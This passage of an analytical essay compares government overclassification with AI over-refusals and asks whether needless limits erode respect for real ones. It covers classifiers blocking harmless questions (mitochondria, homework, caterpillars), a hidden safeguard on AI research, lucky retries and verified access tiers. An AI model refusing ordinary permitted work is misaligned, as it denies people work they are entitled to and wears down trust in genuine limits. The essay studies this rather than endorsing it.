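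Some of the committee's other findings don't fit this account well. It thought that careless breaches of the physical rules, such as those on locking safes, were "reasonably under control", although a casual attitude ought to show up there first. It was much more worried about deliberate leaks, which it suspected came from senior people trying to help their own branch of the military. The committee admitted that it could not count undiscovered leaks, so there may have been more than it knew about.

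It also found that the vast majority of staff understood the need to protect war plans but were somewhat less careful with information less obviously connected to security. Many treated papers without a classification stamp as fit for open discussion, even those marked "For Official Use Only". This suggests that they still took the stamp seriously, and that overclassification had not made them careless about everything.

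### How later reports used the argument

Congress created the Moynihan Commission to study government secrecy. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the commission's 1997 report, describes Stewart's observation as still "very relevant". The commission interviewed officials, examined documents and sent questionnaires to agencies, so it had much broader evidence than the Coolidge Committee.

The evidence is strongest on needless classification. One agency classified a memo about a family day because the person who signed it was working under cover, although the agency could have left out the name. When commission staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

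The chapter has less on lost respect. It mentions that many insiders believe the system classifies too much and still fails to protect the most important secrets. It also cites a 1984 ISOO report of "widespread indifference" to the need-to-know rule, under which people with clearances should see only the secrets their work requires. That indifference could reflect lost respect, but people also ignore rules that slow down their work, and the commission did not separate the two causes.

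The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, blamed overclassification for a different problem. The passages that Goitein quotes describe agencies failing to share what they knew before the attacks. The CIA, for example, did not tell the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and another had obtained a visa. The commission reconstructed in detail who knew what, so its account is some of the best evidence that excessive secrecy does harm. But these officials guarded information too closely, which is nearly the opposite of disregarding the rules.

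Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, link lost respect for classification directly to leaks. They rely on Stewart, the Coolidge Committee and J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO. Leonard told Congress in 2005 that getting people to comply becomes an "uphill road" once they lose faith in the process. He knew the system well, so his view deserves some weight, but he was not reporting a measurement.

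They also cite WikiLeaks, which had recently obtained roughly 725,000 American military and diplomatic documents, as an example of what happens when people with access do not respect the system and the wrong people get clearances. They don't show that overclassification shaped the leaker's attitude, and they acknowledge that leaks have other causes.

In 2023 testimony, Goitein repeats the argument and cites the same three authorities. Readers who see the claim in several official-looking documents may think it has more independent support than it does, because much of that support comes from one sentence by Stewart and a few paragraphs from 1956.

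### How much the government overclassifies

The most quoted estimate of overclassification, 50%, comes from a House hearing in August 2004. Rep. Christopher Shays opened the hearing by saying that earlier committees had "all found it impossible to quantify" the problem, then asked the witnesses to choose between 10% and 90% (*Statement of Rep. Christopher Shays*, 2004).

According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy, and Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, both said they didn't know how much information was overclassified. Shays told Haave that she did know. When he pressed her, she answered, "How about if I say 50-50?", according to Secrecy News' *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004). Leonard, who was then running ISOO, put the figure "almost even beyond 50-50", according to Government Executive's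 *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004). Goitein and Shapiro later cited Haave's answer as an official's estimate, without describing how she arrived at it.

Other estimates range even more widely. The Moynihan Commission collected most of the older ones.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Share needlessly classified | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | A Pentagon science task force | Perhaps as much as 90% of scientific and technical information | The panel's judgement |
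| 1982 | ISOO's director | About 5% | Documents his office had reviewed |
| 1985 | Staff of two House subcommittees | About 90% | What would lose protection under a new system they proposed |
| 1991 | Rodney McDaniel, a former White House security official | About 90% | Personal estimate |
| 1992 | ISOO | 1.5%, and another 1.7% "questionable" | A review of nearly 11,000 documents |
| 1996 | ISOO's director | 5% to 10% "at most" | An interview |
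| 2004 | Carol Haave | 50% | An answer under questioning |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of overclassification. ISOO's reviewers were checking whether documents met the existing rules, which cover almost anything about foreign relations. The people who gave high figures were mostly asking whether the secrecy was worth having. The 1970 task force even thought the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, although it called this impractical in its *Memorandum for the Secretary of Defense*. Classifying a harmless document can comply with the rules, so the estimates of 3% and 90% could both be roughly right.

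ISOO is the only source in the table that reports a count of documents, though it was assessing a system it oversaw. William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave a more careful answer at the 2004 hearing. He thought that about 80% of the information on intelligence sources and methods deserved protection at first, but that much of it stayed secret after the need had passed.

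In 2021, agencies released at least part of about 99% of the documents that members of the public asked them to review. This doesn't establish how much information is overclassified, because requesters choose which documents to ask for, a document counts even if only one paragraph is released, and the information may have been sensitive when an official first classified it.

The argument about respect depends more on how much classification officials believe is needless than on how much actually is. Haave's and Leonard's guesses are better evidence of what officials believe than of the actual amount. Both thought that about half of classification was unjustified, and both had jobs that involved making people follow the rules. Evidently an official can think very poorly of how the government classifies information and still want to protect its secrets.

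### Officials and the public

The argument that overclassification erodes respect for secrets often treats officials with clearances and the public as one group. Officials can expose the secrets they hold by leaving papers in the wrong place or talking to a reporter. Most members of the public have no secrets to expose, but if they lose respect for secrecy, they can distrust the government, sympathise with leakers or vote for people who promise more openness.

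The Coolidge Committee wrote that the press regarded classification stamps with anything from "indifference" to "active contempt", and it also described a casual attitude inside the Defense Department. It did not distinguish the effects of the press's attitude from those of the department's. A journalist with contempt for classification may publish a secret, but usually only after someone with access discloses it.

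Officials also see both trivial and important secrets and can compare them, while the public sees only what comes out, and the stories that spread tend to be funny. A 2005 collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a private research group, included General Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours and a joke about a terrorist attack on Santa Claus. The Navy once kept a report on shark attacks secret even though newspapers had already covered some of the attacks. Someone who knows only these examples can reasonably find the system ridiculous while knowing little about what else it protects.

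In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Goitein notes that polls then found, for the first time since the September 11 attacks, that more Americans worried about counterterrorism restricting liberties too much than about it not going far enough. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later said the government could have avoided the problem by being open from the start. The polls show a change in attitudes, but people were reacting to the surveillance as well as the secrecy. They could object to both and still want the government to protect the names of its spies.

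### How needless rules could make officials careless

Goitein gives the clearest account of how overclassification might affect officials. Following the rules exactly takes a lot of work. Officials have to mark every classified paragraph in every email, move any conversation that might touch on something secret to a secure room, and leave out colleagues without the right clearance. They can do classified work only on secure systems, even when they are travelling or have to be at home. Busy officials start to skip steps, and they can excuse this to themselves because they know that much of the information is not sensitive. This puts real secrets at risk, because officials handle them under the same rules and with the same habits.

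This account combines two effects of overclassification, which can make officials respect the rules less and can also leave them too little time to follow them. Suppose an official handles 100 secret papers a week, of which 50 really need protection, and has time to follow every rule for only 60. If she can't tell which papers are important, she will on average handle 30 of the real secrets properly and 20 carelessly. If her agency stopped classifying the other 50 papers, she would have time to protect all the real secrets. Overclassification therefore leaves some real secrets poorly protected even if she respects the system completely.

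Now suppose she can tell the papers apart. She can protect all 50 real secrets and neglect some of the others, so her low opinion of the needless stamps does little damage. Lost respect is dangerous mainly when officials misjudge which secrets are important, or when they become careless out of habit, whatever the paper. The experiments on unjust laws make some such spillover plausible, but they did not test people who handled secrets for a living.

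Overclassification can also cause leaks without changing anyone's attitude toward secrecy. When agencies classify routine material, people in routine jobs need clearances to do their work. A larger group with access will include more people who are reckless, disgruntled or working for a foreign government.

Goitein also mentions the classified documents that Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence kept after leaving office. She drew no firm conclusions while investigations were under way. The cases show that mishandling happens at the highest level, but not whether overclassification contributed to it.

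### Evidence that people still respect secrecy

In three experiments, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found that participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending foreign policy. Participants also judged government documents to be of higher quality when the researchers presented them as secret, and thought better of decisions that other people had based on secret information. The researchers call this the secrecy heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. These results suggest that overclassification had not made secrecy stamps meaningless to participants.

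These experiments took place after decades of overclassification, so overclassification had not eliminated the prestige of secret information. They are weaker evidence on whether it had reduced that prestige, because the researchers did not vary how many needless secrets people had seen. People may also think secret information is good without being willing to protect it. A reporter may want a document more because it is secret, and an official who wants to win an argument may leak it for the same reason.

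Officials seem to use the same shortcut. Goitein quotes a journalist's account of a retired intelligence official who had noticed that papers without a classification marking sank to the bottom of the pile, so people classified documents to get them read. The Moynihan Commission found that some officials had classified information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. They would have had no reason to do this if they thought everyone ignored the marking. Overclassification may therefore depend on the respect it supposedly destroys, although people could keep exploiting that respect until little was left.

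### Other reasons for leaks

David Pozen, a law professor, gives a different explanation for leaks in "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013). American governments constantly condemn leaks but hardly ever punish them. By his count, prosecutors had brought only about a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in the country's history. Pozen argues that powerful people in government benefit from letting leaks continue, and that this also helps explain the lack of punishment, along with the usual explanation that leakers are hard to catch.

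An administration can use an unofficial disclosure to test an idea, or to explain a secret operation without formally confirming the operation. These planted stories are more believable when reporters also receive real leaks, because readers can't be sure which stories came from the White House. Strict enforcement of the rules against leaking would make every anonymous disclosure look like propaganda.

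On this account, many leakers still respect secrets. They may value secrecy highly but make exceptions when a disclosure suits them. The Coolidge Committee had a similar impression in 1956, when it blamed leaks on senior people promoting their own military services.

Pozen considers overclassification one of the problems that leaks help the government cope with, since they release some information that the formal system should not have kept secret. So overclassification could lead to more leaks even if officials never became cynical. If he is right, a rise in leaks would not by itself show that respect for secrets had fallen, and a government that classified less would still have leaks from people who found them useful.

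### How strong the causal claim is

Recent official work is useful evidence that agencies still classify inconsistently, but it doesn't establish how this affects the people who handle secrets. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reports that inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) "keep finding the same problems" with the guidance agencies give their staff on what to classify. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, focused on overclassification and inconsistent rules at its monthly meetings in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the board said its 2025 work had centred on opportunities for structural reform.

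To show that overclassification reduces respect for secrets, researchers would need to compare places where it is common with places where it is rare. They could have independent reviewers estimate what share of classified documents at several agencies didn't need to be classified, then ask staff how seriously they take the rules and count security violations per thousand documents handled. If staff at the agencies that overclassify most were more careless even with papers they considered important, that would support the claim. The comparison would have to account for workload and undetected violations. Even the basic numbers are hard to get. ISOO stopped counting classification decisions after 2017 because it could not measure them accurately in digital systems.

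Without such a comparison, other causes could explain the same carelessness. The Coolidge Committee listed several that would make officials careless even if every secret were genuine. Foreign spies work quietly, so people forget that they exist. Security training was aimed mostly at junior staff, and its effect had worn off among senior staff. The department did not discipline violators adequately.

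The claim that overclassification weakens respect for real secrets is plausible but largely untested. People with long experience of the system believe it, and their explanation of how it happens makes sense. That is probably enough to justify classifying less, since doing so would also save money and help agencies share information. But the evidence doesn't show how much respect the government has lost through overclassification, or whether the loss has exposed any particular secret.

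## Whether the secrecy findings apply to AI refusals

Even if overclassification does make officials careless with real secrets, over-refusals may affect AI users differently. An official has to keep a secret safe, whereas a user only encounters a refusal. The differences between the two systems suggest that users could lose respect for the limits at least as easily as officials, but that less harm would follow because AI limits depend much less on that respect.

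| Feature | Government secrets | AI refusals | Is lost respect more likely with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Officials protect the secret by following tedious rules | The system withholds the answer by itself | Less likely |
| Penalties | Leaking can bring prosecution | Running into a block usually brings none | Somewhat more likely |
| Freedom to leave | The law binds officials | A company sets the rule, and users can switch | Unclear, since some distrust becomes departure |
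| Speed of correction | Secrets can last 25 years or more | A retry takes seconds and a new filter takes weeks | Less likely after an explained revision, more likely after a lucky retry |
| Ease of checking | Officials can read the document, but the public can't | The user knows her own question | More likely than for the public, about the same as for officials |
| Size and training of the group | More than 4 million people with clearances | A mass public with no training | More likely |

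The last column is reasoning from how the two systems work, not measurement.

### Who has to cooperate

Goitein quotes Leonard, the former head of ISOO, telling Congress that "it's people" who protect information, not markings, safes or alarms. A safe is no use if an official forgets to lock it, but a classifier blocks a question about nerve agents whether or not the user approves.

Users also lack one of the reasons officials lose respect for secrecy rules. Goitein describes busy officials making excuses for the security steps they skip, but a user has no such steps to skip. If she comes to despise an AI's limits, it will be because of the refusals themselves.

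### Penalties and the freedom to leave

A loss of belief in the rules should show up in behaviour sooner among AI users than among officials, because penalties can keep people obeying a rule long after they stop believing in it. An official who thinks a secret is silly still has a strong reason to keep it, whereas a user who rewords a harmless question a dozen times risks very little. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken its usage policy, although it may warn, suspend or remove people it suspects of doing so.

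Threatening people over harmless questions would probably cause far more resentment than refusing to answer them. A developer that wanted its limits to have the force of law would first have to stop applying them to harmless requests, such as homework questions.

Users can also leave more easily than officials can. A biologist who switches to another model no longer encounters the old system's refusals, so her opinion of them is less likely to keep falling, and she has no reason to look for a way around them. In this respect, the freedom to leave protects the limit, because some users who might have defied it leave instead.

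However, the developer may not notice distrust if the users who feel it leave. Suppose 1,000 biologists use a system, 400 of them decide that its limits are arbitrary, and 300 of those 400 leave. A survey of the remaining 700 would find that only 14% distrusted the limits, compared with 40% of the original group. The developer could easily conclude that its filters had done little damage.

The limits are not entirely voluntary either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and has since lifted them. The company has also worked with the government on programmes that decide who gets wider access. Some users may therefore see a refusal as the state's decision, which they can't avoid by switching to another American company. If so, their distrust would be more like distrust of official secrecy.

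### What a correction tells people

Governments correct needless secrecy very slowly. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board estimated that one intelligence agency accumulated about a petabyte of classified records every 18 months, equivalent to 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets filled with text. A full-time reviewer can get through ten cabinets a year, so each petabyte would take one person two million years to review. Most mistakes will therefore still be uncorrected when the people who made them retire.

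An AI developer can correct millions of future refusals by retraining one classifier. Anthropic, for example, replaced the Fable 5 biology filter in about two months. Such corrections ought to limit the damage to user trust, since a user who was blocked in June and gets a good answer in August has evidence that the company notices its mistakes.

The same correction could persuade her that the limit was never needed. A block could disappear for at least three reasons: the classifier has got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, the company has accepted more risk, or the danger was never real. She can't tell which from her own question, but she can look at what stayed blocked. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* calls the August change "a rewrite, not a removal", because professional research subjects still went to a weaker model. A company that thought the danger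 was imaginary would presumably have opened those subjects too.

A partial correction can also make the remaining restrictions look worse. The CIA released the total intelligence budgets for 1997 and 1998, then insisted that earlier figures, back to 1947, had to stay secret. Someone who had accepted the secrecy of all the budgets would find it much harder to accept that only the oldest ones were dangerous. Developers can avoid this by revising restrictions along lines that make sense to outsiders, as the line between lab results and molecular design mostly does.

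Quick changes don't always favour the user. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it said its new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often. A programmer whose request went through in June but not in July might reasonably wonder which version of the rule was right.

A successful retry, like the one that got Claude to help with a short story it had refused, differs from a revision because nobody has corrected anything. Such reversals are likely to weaken respect for the limit, however good the developer's intentions.

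### How easily people can see a mistake

Unnecessary AI refusals can be easier to recognize than unnecessary government secrecy because users know what they asked. A student whose question about mitochondria triggers a filter can judge the refusal immediately, since the question is in her textbook. In contrast, when the US government classified a paragraph of a diplomat's 2006 cable about a wedding in Dagestan, the public couldn't judge that decision until the *New York Times* published the cable. The paragraph explained that the bride's and groom's families hold separate receptions on the first day.

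Each over-refusal is more obvious to a user than a needless secret is to the public. But officials are in much the same position as users, because they can read the documents they handle and see that a paragraph about a wedding is harmless. The argument about overclassification is mainly about officials, so easy checking does not make AI users a special case.

Letting users easily check the blocked information may even help the developer, because it makes a bad motive less plausible. A 1947 memo by an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents on radiation experiments on humans if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. People who know that governments have hidden such things can suspect almost anything about a document they can't read. But Anthropic has no plausible reason to hide what mitochondria do, so blocking that question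 looks stupid rather than corrupt. If frustration alone doesn't make people cheat, as Mullen and Nadler concluded, a block that looks stupid should weaken compliance with other rules less than one that looks corrupt. Limits that protect the company's own business, like the hidden safeguard on AI research, don't get this benefit.

A user can check her own question, but she can't check the threat that the limit is meant to address. Anthropic, for example, justifies its biology safeguards by citing a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. An ordinary user can't examine the evidence for that assessment, just as she couldn't examine a secret file. She therefore has to take the limit's benefit on trust, even though she experiences its drawbacks directly.

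### Numbers and training

More than 4 million people hold American security clearances, so they differ from AI users less in number than in what they know about the rules. Agencies can require training, explain the levels of secrecy and describe what happens when secrets get out. An AI developer usually has only one short notice to explain a limit to a user who is already annoyed.

A large audience also makes extreme reactions more likely, even if the average user barely cares. Suppose one person in 100,000 becomes angry enough to expose a secret or publish a method for getting past a filter. That would be 42 people among 4.2 million with clearances, but 1,000 among 100 million users. However, the developer can often block a method after it is published, whereas the government can't make an exposed secret confidential again.

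### Who resembles a cleared official

Ordinary users don't have sensitive access and a duty to protect it, as officials do, but some people who work in AI have both. The staff who maintain safeguards have the most direct power to weaken them. If they came to believe their work was only for show, they could leave errors uncorrected or skim the reports. But they see the dangerous requests that the filters stop as well as the harmless ones, so they are less likely than users to conclude that all the blocks are mistakes.

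Operators, the businesses that build products on another company's model, have less control over the developer's filters. Their strongest option is to switch to a different model, which moves all their customers at once, including those who have never seen a refusal. Losing one operator's respect could therefore matter more than losing that of many individual users.

The closest match is a professional who has gone through checks to get looser safeguards, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers to security workers in three tiers.

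| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Maximum approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests on systems such as power grids | 25 | None set |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want either of the upper tiers must also state that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network connections. The company advises customers to treat access "like any other privileged access" and give it only to the people who need it. It can withdraw access from those who break its policies. The system is very similar to a security clearance, including the need-to-know rule, although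 losing access is a much lighter penalty than prison.

The argument about officials applies almost directly here. The programme relies partly on organisations telling the truth about their own security, and on administrators keeping each tier separate. A security firm that thought the whole system was pointless might claim security measures it didn't have, or let an unapproved colleague use an approved account. Anyone who stole that account would then face looser safeguards. This is conjecture, but disrespect for the system among a small group could matter more than irritation among millions of users.

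Approved users still run into over-refusals. Anthropic warns that, while it refines its safeguards, its systems may block work that a user's tier allows. Someone who has proved her identity, described her job and accepted extra duties has good reason to be more annoyed by this than a casual user. She also knows the rules well enough to recognise a real mistake. Researchers could check whether approved organisations that get many mistaken blocks follow the security requirements less carefully than those that get few.

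Over-refusals could weaken the programme even if everyone respects it. A filter that blocks routine security work pushes ordinary programmers to apply for looser safeguards, just as needless classification increases the number of people with clearances. Anthropic says everyday secure development shouldn't require approval, and it also says high demand is delaying reviews for Red Team Access. It is unknown how much of that demand comes from mistaken blocks.

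Some professionals with the same complaint cannot get such access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, but the programme is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. An independent biologist can therefore be as expert as the researchers in the programme and still be blocked.

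### Workplace software and moderated platforms

Workplace security software is in some ways a better comparison for AI refusals than state secrecy is. An employer imposes it on people who mostly mean no harm, it gets in the way of their work, and it keeps running whatever they think of it. Employees can't switch to a competitor as easily as AI users can, though they can sometimes avoid using the software.

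*My Privacy for their Security* (2022) describes the views of 22 employees on such software. Ten expressed a lack of trust, often because they thought the employer was withholding information about what the software did, while five said they trusted their employer and considered the data collection necessary. Three had discovered that the software had added security certificates to their devices without warning. Even the distrustful employees understood why the company needed the software, so a person can evidently distrust whoever runs a safeguard and still accept its purpose. Over-refusals would leave trust in genuine AI restrictions intact only if AI users could do the same. The study is small, and its participants were worried about monitoring rather than mistaken blocks.

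*BYOD Security* (2022) found a similar split between attitudes and behaviour in an Australian survey of people who use their own devices for work. In the survey, 74.07% agreed with their company's network security policies, but 35.72% of responses on the drawbacks said that employees avoid some resources and data because of the security measures. The first percentage matches 20 out of 27 people, so the survey may have been very small. It still illustrates how people can endorse a rule and work around the nuisance it causes. If biologists started to move away from an AI company's best model, the company would not know from this alone that they opposed its limits.

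The two studies also suggest what might preserve acceptance. *User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (2015) asked people about tools that let organisations decrypt and examine web traffic. The largest group, 802 of 1,028 respondents, weighed the benefits against the intrusion. They were more likely than others to find some uses acceptable, but they believed organisations should earn the public's trust, and they wanted to be able to opt out. One of them argued that nobody should expect privacy on someone else's computer. AI users may be less accommodating because they regard their questions as their own, even though the company owns the model.

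*MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework of human factors in cybersecurity, links employees' trust in security systems to how effective they think the measures are, and links that trust to their willingness to comply. Over-refusals could therefore lower or raise trust. A filter that blocks a question about caterpillars seems to work badly, but a user might also assume that such a strict filter catches the real threats.

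Content moderation on social media resembles AI refusals even more closely. A private company applies its rules to large numbers of people, automated systems make many of the decisions, and a user whose harmless post is removed can see at once that it was harmless. Users can leave, and the company can restore the post within hours. The main difference is that a post has an audience, so someone who loses one may feel silenced in front of other people. Someone who gets an over-refusal has usually lost only a private answer, so moderation mistakes may well provoke stronger feelings about fairness. Platforms also depend on users to report dangerous posts, so losing their respect could weaken moderation, but it could not weaken a classifier in that way.

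Researchers could test this directly by asking people whose harmless posts had been removed whether platforms should still remove bomb-making instructions, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who had not had harmless posts removed. The two systems are similar enough for this test to be informative, but we can't predict the result from that similarity.

### How distrust could weaken a limit that still works

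If users' contempt can't open a filter, it can still affect whether the filter stays in place and how well the company maintains it.

The most obvious risk is that over-refusals reduce public support for limits on AI help with weapons, though this remains conjecture. Voters who think AI limits are ridiculous may oppose laws that require them, and a company may then find it easier to drop the limits. When Anthropic said in September that it had found cases of its systems being potentially useful for biological weapons development, the claim "met some skepticism", according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*. Reuters does not connect this skepticism to refusals. The sceptics may have remembered the mitochondria screenshots, or they may have thought that a company about to sell shares had an interest in making its product sound powerful.

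Commercial pressure to reduce mistaken blocks is much better documented. Anthropic advertises fewer false positives as a product improvement. When it apologised for the hidden safeguard on AI research, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". This pressure is mostly beneficial, because a more accurate filter helps everyone except attackers.

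A company can also reduce complaints by changing what it forbids. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Some of the improvement therefore came from allowing more requests rather than from identifying forbidden ones more accurately. The change may have been sensible, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them. No documentation shows that customers' complaints caused it, let alone that their loss of respect did. Customers who fully accept the need for limits still want their work to go through, so lost time is enough to explain the pressure on the company.

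Distrust could also reduce reports of misuse. Anthropic asks people to email its safety team about harmful outputs, but someone who finds a way past a filter can report it, post it publicly or do nothing. People who don't take the filter seriously have less reason to help fix it. If ten users independently discover the same flaw and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the company has a 65% chance of receiving at least one report. If contempt for the filter halves each user's chance of reporting, that figure falls to 40%. The example is invented and the effect is conjecture, but the company would struggle to notice it, because a fall in reports looks the same as a fall in misuse.
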